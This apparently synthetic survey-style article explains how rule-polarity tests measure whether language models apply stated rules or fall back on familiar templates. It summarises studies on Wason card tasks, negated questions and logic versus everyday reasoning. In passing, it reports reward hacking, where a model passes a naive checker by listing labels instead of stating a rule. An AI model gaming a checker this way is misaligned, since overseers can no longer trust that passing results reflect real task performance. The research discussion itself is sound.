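# Do reasoning-trained language models stop relying on surface templates? Evidence from tests that reverse a rule

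## What a rule-polarity test measures

Given a rule and a case, a language model can reach the right answer by applying the rule. It can also reach it without using the rule, through a surface template, which is a learned pairing of a familiar wording or problem type with a usual answer. A rule-polarity test presents the same case under a rule and then under the reversal of that rule. The correct answer changes while the wording stays nearly the same, so a model that relies on a template gets one of the two wrong.

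No standard benchmark is called a rule-polarity test, but researchers have built roughly similar tests as contrast sets, counterfactual tasks and policy stress tests. These tests have become more interesting since 2024 because developers now train many models to reason at length in writing before they answer. It isn't obvious whether that training makes models rely less on templates or just makes them write more before applying one.

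### One claim under two rules

Suppose an insurer gives a model the rule "Approve claims filed within 30 days of the loss and reject all others" and a claim filed on day 12. A model that applies the rule will give the correct answer, "approve". So will a model that ignores the rule but has learned from many insurance documents that prompt claims usually get paid. Testing a hundred more claims of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, because both would give the same answer every time.

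Swapping "approve" and "reject" changes the rule to "Reject claims filed within 30 days of the loss and approve all others." The correct answer for the claim from day 12 is now "reject", but the template still yields "approve". The standard condition is the version in which the usual answer is correct, and the reversed condition is the version in which the rule makes that answer wrong.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested the same contrast on a broader set of tasks. They asked models to add in base 10 and in base 9, and to run programs in Python and in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. Their default condition was the one that most examples of the task in existing text assume. Someone testing models on insurance claims also has to establish the default, and a simple way is to leave the rule out and see what the model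 answers.

A careful tester also adds a late claim, say from day 45, for which the two rules give the opposite pair of answers. Otherwise a model that simply tends to answer "approve" looks the same as one with a template about prompt claims. In *Which Differences Matter?*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) build each set of four questions by crossing two rules with two states of affairs, chosen so that the right answer changes whenever either one changes. In one of their examples, a model that always gives the same answer and a model that reacts to the state of affairs but ignores the rule each get half of the questions right, but neither can get all four right. A small Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on related rules answered 53.1% of the single questions correctly but got all four right in only 13.2% of the sets.

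### The scores

A test with paired prompts gives five measures. The first two are the model's accuracy in the standard condition and its accuracy in the reversed condition. The polarity gap is the standard accuracy minus the reversed accuracy. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model changes its answer when the rule changes. Joint accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly.

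Suppose three imaginary models, called Habit, Coin and Mixed, are tested on 100 pairs of prompts, each with a standard and a reversed version. Habit always gives the usual answer. Coin picks "approve" or "reject" at random. Mixed answers 95 of the standard prompts and 70 of the reversed ones correctly.

| Model | Standard | Reversed | Polarity gap | Flip rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
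| Habit | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0% | 0% |
| Coin | about 50% | about 50% | about 0 | about 50% | about 25% |
| Mixed | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 65–75% | 65–70% |

Habit and Coin both have an average accuracy of 50%, although Habit has a perfect template and Coin has none. A small polarity gap doesn't by itself indicate skill. Coin has no gap because it has no skill in either condition, and only its joint accuracy of 25% (50% × 50%) reveals this.

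Mixed has a range because the number of fully correct pairs depends on which pairs contain its errors. It makes 5 errors in the standard condition and 30 in the reversed one. If the 5 are in the same pairs as some of the 30, then 30 pairs contain an error and 70 are fully correct. If they are in other pairs, 35 contain an error and 65 are fully correct. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) gives the general limits. With n pairs and c correct answers out of 2n, the number of fully correct pairs lies between c − n (or zero, if that is negative) and c/2. Mixed has 165 correct answers out of 200, which allows 65 to 82 fully correct pairs, but only 70 of its reversed answers are correct, so the maximum is 70. Johnson and Marasović call this score contrast set consistency. The idea goes back to *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*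 (2020), which counts a model as consistent on a set of near-identical examples only if it gets every one right.

Joint accuracy rises with ordinary accuracy, whether or not the model has become more consistent within pairs. Johnson and Marasović compare a model with 130 correct answers and 45 correct pairs against one with 150 correct answers and 55 correct pairs. If 150 correct answers are scattered at random over 100 pairs, only 37.1% of the arrangements give 55 or fewer correct pairs. With 130 correct answers, 93.0% of the arrangements give 45 or fewer, so that model's correct answers cluster in whole pairs more than chance would usually produce. The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard, which a polarity gap puts in doubt. For Mixed, a fairer reference uses the two accuracies separately, giving an expected joint accuracy of 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%, by chance alone.

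The flip rate needs even more care. With only two possible answers, a pair counts as a flip even when the model is wrong both times, so a model that did the opposite of every instruction would have a flip rate of 100% and a joint accuracy of zero. Coin also flips on half the pairs by chance. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) address both problems in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, which studies models that read a written policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then judge the actions safe or unsafe. They run each identical prompt three times to measure how often the verdict changes when the prompt doesn't, and subtract that rate from the flip rate after the policy is reworded. They also record the direction of the flips. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Unlike a flip rate alone, flips that follow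 the change in the rule are evidence that the model used it.

### A simple model of the gap

One can turn the two accuracies into an estimate of how often a model leans on its template. Suppose that with probability t the model gives the template's answer. Otherwise it applies the stated rule, and does so correctly with probability a. In the standard condition the template is always right, so standard accuracy is

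S = (1 − t)a + t.

In the reversed condition the template is always wrong, and only correct uses of the rule count:

R = (1 − t)a.

Subtracting R from S gives S − R = t, so the polarity gap is the rate of template use. For Mixed, t = 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, and a = 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93. On this reading, Mixed uses the template in a quarter of the cases and applies the rule correctly in about 93% of the rest. Coin has t = 0 and a = 0.5. Habit has t = 1, and its a is undefined because it never applies a rule.

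This assumes that the two rules are equally hard to apply. If the model applies the reversed rule with a lower accuracy, b, the gap becomes t + (1 − t)(a − b), and a model with no template, but with a = 0.95 and b = 0.70, produces the same scores as Mixed. Wu and colleagues explicitly attribute a drop in accuracy to the default only if the default and altered tasks are similarly hard. They also check whether the model understands the altered condition at all, for instance by asking for the next whole number after a given one in base 9. A general preference for one answer word is also a serious confounder.

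Psychologists developed a similar model decades ago. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, recounts how Larry Jacoby set up memory tests in 1991 in which familiarity and deliberate recollection led to the same response in one condition and to opposite responses in another. He then estimated recollection from the difference between the conditions. Critics objected to the method's assumptions that the two processes are independent and that each works the same way in both conditions. The second assumption corresponds to "equally hard" in the present model. Critics also reported correlations between the estimates of the two processes that independence would not predict, and Jacoby's side replied that such correlations arise from pooling data over items or people.

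The equations above also assume that the template acts first and the rule applies only when the template doesn't supply the answer. *ABrox*, a description of software for comparing statistical models, calls this order the Stroop model. It contrasts it with the process dissociation model, in which control comes first and the automatic answer gets through only when control fails. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* gives the formulas for putting control first. Control equals accuracy in the condition where both processes agree, minus the error rate where they conflict. The automatic part equals that error rate divided by one minus control. For Mixed, control is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 and the automatic part is 0.30/0.35, about 0.86. The same two accuracies therefore support both "the template takes over in 25% of cases" and "control fails in 35% of cases,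 and the template then usually supplies the answer". Because S and R can't distinguish between these accounts, t is an interpretation of the measured gap.

A task with more than two possible answers allows a partial check, because it shows which wrong answer the model gives. In the Stroop task, a person sees a colour word in coloured ink and has to name the ink. *CogBattery* (2026) reports a text version for language models. The rule never changes, so the task is only related to a polarity test, but habit and rule agree in some trials and conflict in others. Models scored 0.926 where word and colour matched and 0.555 where they didn't, which gives t = 0.371 under the mixture model. When word and colour conflicted, models answered with the word itself 0.376 of the time, so nearly all of the estimated template use appears as the error it predicts. People scored 0.976 and 0.925, which gives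 t = 0.051, and answered with the word 0.042 of the time. The excess over humans was much smaller, 0.089, in models with 27 billion parameters or more.

### Reversal and other changes to a prompt

Testers alter prompts in several ways that resemble a reversal and measure something else.

Deleting the rule is a clear test only when the rest of the prompt settles the case. If the sentence about 30 days is removed from the insurer's prompt, the correct answer depends on the remaining rules, and if there are none, "approve" is a reasonable guess. *LPG* (2026) tests guardrail models, which check text against a list of policies, by deleting the one policy that the text violates. An "unsafe" verdict is then no longer justified, but the models' verdicts did not reliably change.

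Redefining a term keeps the rule's wording but changes what a word or symbol in it means. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models small programs together with a formal definition of the language. In one version, the definition made "+" subtract and "−" add. Another version replaced the familiar symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly any training text contains. Comparing the two is useful because the letters are unfamiliar but don't have a strong old meaning to override, as the swapped signs do. Across 11 models, accuracy on a program's final state reached 90% under the normal definitions and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points as the meanings were altered and the programs became more complex. A redefinition is more demanding than a reversed verdict, though, because the model has to apply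 the new meaning at every step of a program rather than swap "approve" and "reject" once at the end.

Negating the question changes neither the rule nor the facts. When "Should the insurer approve this claim?" becomes "Should the insurer refuse this claim?", a yes becomes a no even though the decision about the claim is the same. Johnson and Marasović quote a factual pair of this kind, in which the first question is which of two plant genera has more species and the second is which has fewer. Such pairs often reveal a preference for one answer word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether an action was wise and then reversed the question. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "No" both times, so they would have seemed cautious if only the original question had been asked. They answered "Yes" 15–20% of the time to the original wording and, with one exception, 9–26%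 of the time to the reversed wordings.

A paraphrase changes the wording of a rule but not its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. Weng and colleagues had three annotators certify that each rewritten policy matched the original in force, scope, exceptions and three other respects. These rewrites still changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts changed on a plain rerun. As they point out, stability under paraphrase means little on its own, because a judge that ignores the policy altogether would also be stable. It is informative when paired with a reversal, since a model that applies the rule should keep its answer when the rule is paraphrased and change it when the rule is reversed.

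### Reasoning training and thinking modes

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The oldest way to get one is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking for it with an instruction such as "think step by step". This changes only the prompt, so it also works on non-reasoning models, which developers have trained to follow instructions but not to write at length before answering.

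Reasoning training changes the model itself. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented early case. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from its base model, V3, and trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model's outputs more probable when they earn a reward. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and automatic rules reward a correct answer in the required format, so nobody has to grade the reasoning. During training the responses got longer, the results improved, and the model began to go back over its earlier steps. For R1, DeepSeek added more stages: fine-tuning on worked solutions, another round of reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the base model afresh on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and a last round of reinforcement learning on more varied prompts. OpenAI's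 o1 came earlier, but OpenAI published neither its chains of thought nor its training recipe.

Smaller models often learn to produce a long chain of thought by training on another model's output. According to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning in this way into Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Other models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the long chain of thought on or off. This lets a tester vary only the chain while holding the model's weights fixed, whereas a comparison of R1 with V3 includes all the effects of R1's later training.

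### Why the chain might help, and why it might not

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Without a chain of thought, a model given the reversed insurance rule has to apply the rule to the number of days and produce the unusual verdict in one step, despite a strong bias towards "approve". With a chain of thought, it can first write that the rule rejects claims from the first 30 days and that this claim came on day 12, which makes "reject" more likely when it writes the verdict.

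There is some evidence that the content of a chain has this kind of effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) interfered with the reasoning of a model that decides whether to intervene. The model changed 27.7% of its decisions when only part of its reasoning was left in place, and 40.3% when neutral filler replaced the reasoning. Much of that change comes from disrupting the usual format, but the difference between the two figures suggests that the words also mattered. Marjanović and colleagues found that when a prompt contradicts what R1 learned in training, R1 usually notes the conflict in its chain and then follows the prompt. *LPG* reports that with explicit reasoning, 89.1% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's verdicts stayed the same when the policy list was reshuffled, up from 79.6% without it.

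An improvement of this sort may lower t or only raise a. Suppose t stays at 0.25 while a, the accuracy in applying rules, rises from 0.80 to 0.95 because the model makes fewer mistakes in counting days. Reversed accuracy rises from 60% to about 71%, and standard accuracy rises from 85% to about 96%. The gap is still 25 points because the model depends on its template as much as before. Someone who looked only at reversed accuracy could mistake the model's greater competence for a gain in rule-following.

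The training signal gives some reason to expect that outcome. A reward for correct final answers favours the rule over the template only on problems where the two give different answers, and such problems may be rare in ordinary collections of maths and coding problems. *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* gives an example in which a model sees labelled plants and must write a rule that explains the labels. "Plants with purple leaves are toxic" is the intended kind of rule, but a list stating that plant 1 is toxic and plant 2 is safe also passes a naive checker, and only renaming the plants exposes the shortcut. Reward can even remove the reasoning. In the experiments of *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), guessing the label directly received at least as much reward as reasoning about it, and the chains of thought shrank to almost nothing after about 70 training steps.

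A long chain can also follow the template from start to finish. If it opens by restating the familiar problem instead of the one in the prompt, the reasoning that follows can be valid but answer the wrong question. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's chains have a regular structure, in which the model defines the problem, breaks it into parts and then goes over the same ground repeatedly, and that R1 tends to return to formulations it has already tried. Extending a chain in this way would not correct a misstated problem. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), which tested models on the effects of real policies, found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly where the true answer was also the intuitive one. Accuracy was 79.6% overall, but 39% on a case about daycare fines and 38% on one about laws on carrying guns.

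A model can follow the template even after it has worked out the right answer. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks asked several systems whether to walk or drive to the car wash. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In one run with thinking switched on, DeepSeek R1 reached that answer in its chain of thought, then began to treat the question as a riddle and told the user to walk. This was a single informal run, so it does not show how often this happens.

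## Negated conditions in logic tasks

Adding "not" can reverse a rule while leaving the rest of the prompt almost unchanged. A model that responds to the other words but ignores the "not" is relying on a simple surface template, and it will treat a rule and its negation alike. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

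### Wason's card puzzle

Each problem gives a rule and four cards and asks which cards one has to turn over to check the rule. Suppose the rule is "If the number is prime, then the letter is lowercase", every card has a number on one side and a letter on the other, and the visible faces are 7, 8, b and B. Only a prime number paired with an uppercase letter can break the rule, so the cards to turn are the 7, which might have an uppercase letter behind it, and the B, which might have a prime number. The b is irrelevant because a lowercase letter can go with any number. Fewer than 10% of people get such problems right, and a common wrong answer is 7 and b.

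Wason attributed the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for cards on which both parts of the rule come true. Later psychologists proposed matching bias, the tendency to choose the cards that repeat the words of the rule and to ignore its negations. Both explanations predict that people choose 7 and b for the plain rule, but their predictions differ once the rule contains a "not".

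| Rule | Correct cards | Matching bias | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| If prime, then lowercase (if p then q) | 7, B | 7, b | 7, b |
| If prime, then not lowercase (if p then not q) | 7, b | 7, b | 7, B |
| If not prime, then lowercase (if not p then q) | 8, B | 7, b | 8, b |
| If not prime, then not lowercase (if not p then not q) | 8, b | 7, b | 8, B |

In "if p then not q", the forbidden combination is a prime number with a lowercase letter, so the cards to turn are 7 and b. Someone who overlooks the "not" and picks the cards named in the rule also gets this right. The matching template therefore works on the negated rule and fails on the plain one. This makes the negated rule the standard condition for that template and the plain rule the reversed one, although the wording suggests the opposite. A tester who compared only these two rules might conclude that a model handles negation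 very well when it is ignoring it. The other two forms help to catch this, because in "if not p then q" both matching cards are wrong. Over the four forms, a model that always matched would get a quarter of the problems right, and one that always looked for confirmation would get none.

### Nine models on 160 problems

Abe and colleagues put each of 20 descriptive and 20 deontic rules into all four forms. Descriptive rules connect arbitrary things, such as primes and lowercase letters. Deontic rules concern what someone must or must not do, as in "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room." People usually find deontic rules easier. The negated version of the lamp rule uses "must not enter" rather than "need not enter", because no visitor can break a rule that only lets him stay outside, so there would be no card to turn.

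Four of the models were reasoning-trained: OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion. The five non-reasoning models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and OLMo 2 32B from the Allen Institute for AI. Under the basic prompt, the models had to answer with only the card numbers. The non-reasoning models had 10 tokens for this, while the reasoning models could write at least 6,000 tokens before answering, so their thinking was evidently on. The non-reasoning models were also tested with a separate chain-of-thought prompt and 6,000 tokens. An answer counted as correct only if it contained both right cards and no others.

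| Model | Deontic, basic prompt | Descriptive, basic prompt | Deontic, chain-of-thought prompt | Descriptive, chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40.0% | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 38.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% | 28.7% | 43.8% | 10.0% |
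| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% | 83.8% | 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% | 57.5% | 41.2% |

Three of the reasoning models were nearly perfect on deontic rules, and no non-reasoning model came close under the basic prompt. But gpt-oss-20b, another reasoning model, did worse than the non-reasoning Gemma 3 27B. The reasoning models' lead was much smaller on descriptive rules, where Llama tied with Qwen3-14B. Asking for a chain of thought helped Llama with deontic rules but hurt it with descriptive ones, and it hurt the two larger Gemma models on both. The models differ in maker, size and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Some may also have seen more worked solutions to Wason's famous puzzle than others.

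### Which cards the models got wrong

The card choices are more informative than the totals. On deontic rules with the basic prompt, gpt-oss-20b picked the correct card for the "then" part in 55% of the "if p then q" problems, 95% of the "if p then not q" problems, 40% of the "if not p then q" problems and 90% of the "if not p then not q" problems. A correct answer must include this card, so accuracy on each form can't exceed these percentages. That limits the model to 56 correct answers out of 80. It got 54, so its accuracy on each form must be close to the limit.

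So gpt-oss-20b did far better when the "then" part contained a "not". Matching predicts this, because the card that repeats the rule's words is the right one in that case. Given "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door", it correctly chose the sunny card, but it also chose the guard unlocking the door instead of the guard who was leaving. Under the mixture model from the previous section, the difference between 95% and 55% on the first two forms would mean that gpt-oss-20b used the template for the second card about 40% of the time. This estimate is rough because each form has only 20 deontic problems, so one answer changes the score by 5 percentage points.

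When the "then" part of a deontic rule had no "not", Llama wrongly chose the matching card in 62.5% of problems and gpt-oss-20b did so in 52.5%, so a long chain of thought evidently didn't protect the smaller gpt-oss model very much. When the prompt included two solved examples, one deontic and one descriptive, gpt-oss-20b's deontic accuracy rose to 91.2% and the matching error almost disappeared. The answers in those examples differed from the answers to the test problems, so the model can't have gained by copying them. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, made no deontic errors even with the basic prompt.

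The template is clearest in Gemma 3 4B's results. Its deontic accuracy on the four forms, in the order of the first table, was 0%, 50%, 5% and 15%, so most of its correct answers came where matching gives the right answer. Gemma 3 27B matched heavily on descriptive rules. It chose the correct second card 80% of the time when that card repeated the rule's words, and 5% of the time when it did not. Gemma 3 12B often made a different mistake, which neither bias predicts. In 75% of the plain deontic problems, it turned the card on which the condition was false, such as "rainy" for the rule about sunny weather.

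With descriptive rules, the larger reasoning models usually found both correct cards but added a third. In one problem, a card without a musical note must not have a feeling word on its other side. The cards show a note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast". Both gpt-oss models chose the percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", but the answer key excludes "Fast".

The prompt may explain some of the errors, because it omits that each card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other. "Fast" is not a musical note, so a feeling word behind it would break the rule as written. The same literal reading requires an extra card for "if p then q" but not for "if p then not q", and the reasoning models did add cards to the first form and rarely to the second. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since "if not p then q" would require all four cards and the models seldom chose all four. But if it is roughly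 right, the descriptive scores understate what these models can do, and part of the advantage of deontic rules comes from clearer cards.

A similar doubt applies to *Immediate Inference* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested elementary steps such as going from "All S are P" to "No S are non-P". On these rewrites, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 97.9% and the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 scored 60.6%. But when told that "All S are P" is true, o3 correctly called "No S are P" false only 22.8% of the time, against 73.3% for GPT-4.1. All four of o3's low scores in that part of the test are on inferences that require at least one S to exist. Traditional logic assumes this and modern logic doesn't, so o3 may have been following the modern convention while the answer key followed the traditional one. However, o3 wasn't consistent, because 96.8% of the time it accepted a rewrite that needs the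 same assumption.

### Negated questions about probability

Unlike the Wason problems, which have a "not" in the rule, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) puts the negation in the question. The paper tests 29 models on short inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir must be at a party, it follows that he will probably be there. A model should answer "yes" when asked whether this is true and "no" when asked whether it is false. The benchmark has 14,320 prompts and covers ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones, such as concluding from "might" that something is probable.

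| Affirmative question | Negated question | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | Is it false that…? | 71.0% | 58.4% | 12.5 |
| Is it correct that…? | Is it incorrect that…? | 69.9% | 56.0% | 13.9 |
| Is it probable that…? | Is it not probable that…? | 71.4% | 56.5% | 15.0 |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | 48.8% | 18.8 |
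| Does it follow that…? | Does it not follow that…? | 67.7% | 29.2% | 38.4 |

These figures pool all the models, but some of the best ones had the most trouble with "Does it not follow that…?" Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B each scored at least 60 points lower on it than on the other negated questions. Gemma 4 31B got about half of all the "follow" questions right, affirmative and negated combined. If it got about 98% of the affirmative ones right, as it did on affirmative questions in general, it must have got almost every negated one wrong. Guessing would have got about half of the negated ones right, so the model was systematically answering the opposite question.

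One fairly innocent explanation is that "Does it not follow that…?" can be a rhetorical way of asking for agreement, in which case "yes" means that the conclusion does follow. Hasan and colleagues checked this by comparing "incorrect" with "not correct" and "invalid" with "not valid", which have the same literal meaning. With the "not" wording, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Opus's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. The word "not" can't fully explain the errors, because accuracy on "Is it not probable that…?" held up about as well as on "Is it false that…?"

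Testing valid and invalid inferences with both affirmative and negated questions also exposes models that favor one answer. DeepSeek-R1 32B answered "yes" to most questions. Its accuracy on valid inferences fell from 95.3% with affirmative questions to 8.7% with negated ones, while its accuracy on invalid inferences rose from 34.9% to 94.2%. The results on valid inferences alone would have looked like a complete failure to notice negation. To catch this bias, the benchmark scores each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no". Random guessing would score 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored higher, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675.

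Almost none of this evidence tests reasoning models as they normally run. Hasan and colleagues turned thinking off for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, set gpt-oss to its lowest reasoning level, and took the first answer token as the model's answer. They say they disabled chain of thought wherever a model allowed it, but they don't give the settings for Claude or Gemma 4. The large drops on "Does it not follow that…?" are therefore best read as errors in direct answers. The results don't show whether thinking would correct these errors, and an answer-only format may put a reasoning-trained model at a disadvantage.

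### Tracking polarity without a chain of thought

Two studies examined how models internally handle polarity when they have to answer immediately. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026), the model reads an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", then picks T for true, F for false or U for unknown. The researchers compared the model's scores for these three letters as its next token, so it wrote no text before answering.

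Their hypothesis is that the model works out two things. One is whether the assumption and the claim describe the same event, which gives m = 1 if they do and m = 0 if they don't. The other is whether their polarities agree. If an affirmative sentence has polarity +1 and a negated one −1, the result is

r = m × (polarity of the assumption) × (polarity of the claim).

The answer is T for r = 1, F for r = −1 and U for r = 0. In the example about John, r = 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the claim is false. If both sentences contain "did not", the two factors of −1 multiply to +1, so the claim is true.

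Qwen3-8B answered almost all the matching pairs correctly, and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, got 93.3% right. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, two of the seven models of this size that the researchers screened, could not do the task and answered T almost every time.

To test the hypothesis, Doan and colleagues trained a procedure to find a 64-dimensional part of a model's internal state (a long list of numbers at a chosen layer and word) that carries a given variable. They then ran the model on one prompt, replacing that part with its values from a second prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged. When they replaced the part for agreement in polarity, the answer changed or stayed the same as predicted in over 99% of cases in both models. This includes a control in which both sentences of the second prompt had the opposite polarity, so the answer should have stayed the same. They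 had found this part using only "did not", but it also worked for "never" and "failed to", so it doesn't depend on the word "not".

The swapped part may not be a general code for polarity. When the assumption and the claim match, their polarities agree exactly when the answer is T, so the swapped part could hold the model's decision instead. The swap also stopped working reliably when the second prompt described a different event. Performance was weaker on ordinary sentences. On 155 groups of four related sentence pairs from MNLI, a standard collection, Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of individual items right but got all four right in only 54.8% of the groups.

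*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) comes closer to a rule-polarity test because it reverses the rule itself. The standard rule is "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and the reversed rule swaps the two animals. Each prompt also contains eight solved examples. The researchers ran a model on the standard rule with a number above 5, where the answer is "dog", and replaced its whole internal state at the last token in one layer with the state from another prompt.

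| Source of the replacement | Answer to that prompt | Result if the layer holds the truth of the condition | Result if the layer holds the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, number not above 5 | cat | cat | cat |
| Reversed rule, number above 5 | cat | dog | cat |
| Reversed rule, number not above 5 | dog | cat | dog |

The last two rows distinguish the possibilities. In Gemma 3 4B, replacements around layers 21 and 22 almost always transferred whether the condition was true. For example, a replacement from the reversed rule with a number above 5 left the answer at "dog", even though the answer to its original prompt was "cat". One layer later, replacements transferred the answer word instead. The model therefore determines whether the number is above 5 before it chooses which animal to name. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B showed the same order, and the result met the researchers'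 criterion in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language.

The second step was harder to isolate. Thavarasa and Sukumar found a part of the state that switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly, but it had almost no effect on a rule with "fox" and "owl". They found no general component that assigns answers to conditions, although their probes don't rule one out. The solved examples also complicate the result, because a model could learn from them which animal goes with which condition without using the wording of the rule.

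Both studies selected models that could already do the task, so they show what is possible in a single step, not what is typical. Even so, a chain of thought clearly isn't necessary for every reversal. With thinking off in both cases, Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect on "did not" but got only 41.0% of the valid inferences right when Hasan and colleagues negated the question. The difference probably comes from how much else the model has to work out and how ambiguous the question is. Neither of the internal studies tests a reversal that goes against a strong habit. Ordinary text doesn't make "dog" the usual answer for numbers above 5, so a model can follow the swapped rule there and still fall back on a template when the reversed answer is unusual.

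## Logical form against everyday meaning

Solving the card puzzle requires attention to logical form, and a model that only matches the words of the rule fails. But a model can also use logical form as a template. After training on many maths and logic problems, it might learn to turn every argument into letters and apply a textbook schema, even when the subject of the argument makes the result absurd. Problems where formal logic and ordinary understanding give different answers can expose this habit.

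### Two arguments with one form

*RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) contains 12,800 pairs of arguments that differ only in the name of a country or a category. For example, if Anne is in Stockholm or somewhere in Germany, and she is not in Germany, it follows that she is in Stockholm. This argument has the form "A or B; not B; therefore A". Replacing Germany with Sweden keeps the form, but anyone who knows where Stockholm is will reject the conclusion, because Anne cannot be in Stockholm without being in Sweden.

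The answer key accepts the German version and rejects the Swedish one. The rejection is based on psychology experiments in which most people avoided such conclusions, often answering that nothing follows. Classical logic doesn't support the rejection, even if one adds that Stockholm is in Sweden, because the premises then contradict each other and a contradiction implies everything. So a model that accepts both conclusions makes no error in formal logic, but it applies a different standard from the one most people use.

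For a model that relies on a formal template, the German version is the standard condition and the Swedish version is the reversed one, although a fact about the world reverses the answer rather than a stated rule. The seven models in the original test are now old, and none was reasoning-trained. GPT-4o accepted every conclusion in the German version but rejected only 15% of those in the Swedish version, an accuracy gap of 85 points. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had the best joint accuracy, at 61%.

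In a side experiment in the same paper that is more relevant today, Chan and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had extra training on propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The extra training raised accuracy on the German kind from 94.7% to 97.2% and cut accuracy on the Swedish kind from 65.7% to 20.7%. The gap grew from 29 to 76.5 points, even though the researchers had told both versions to use commonsense knowledge. The experiment covers only one model, but it shows that training in formal logic can strengthen a model's reliance on a formal template.

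Prompting for a chain of thought had a milder effect on GPT-3.5. Its accuracy on the Swedish kind fell from 90.9% to 71.8%, but its accuracy on the German kind rose from 59.9% to 91.8%, because the model had previously rejected too many good conclusions. Joint accuracy rose from 50.8% to 65.4%.

### Two standards of correctness

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, compared reasoning-trained models with non-reasoning ones on 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns. Every pattern has two labels, one for whether standard formal logic counts it as valid and one for whether people accept it in everyday reasoning. The labels agree on four patterns and disagree on these six:

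| Example | Formal logic | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 isn't 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | Valid | Rejected |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Valid | Rejected |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Invalid | Accepted |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | Invalid | Accepted |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | Invalid | Accepted |
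| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Invalid | Accepted |

The blue car example is valid because classical logic treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B", which is true whenever A is false. In the cake example, logic requires only that at least one of the two options is allowed, and that option could be the fruit.

The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined" when asked whether the conclusion follows. The prompt didn't specify a standard for judging this. The next table gives the share of answers that matched the everyday label. According to the paper, the models in each Qwen3 or OLMo pair share a base model. But the paper gives the size of the thinking Qwen3 model as 80 billion parameters in one place and 30 billion in others, so that pair may not be well matched.

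| Model | Valid but rejected in everyday reasoning | Invalid but accepted in everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 thinking | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 instruct, chain-of-thought prompt | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 22.5% | 34.6% |
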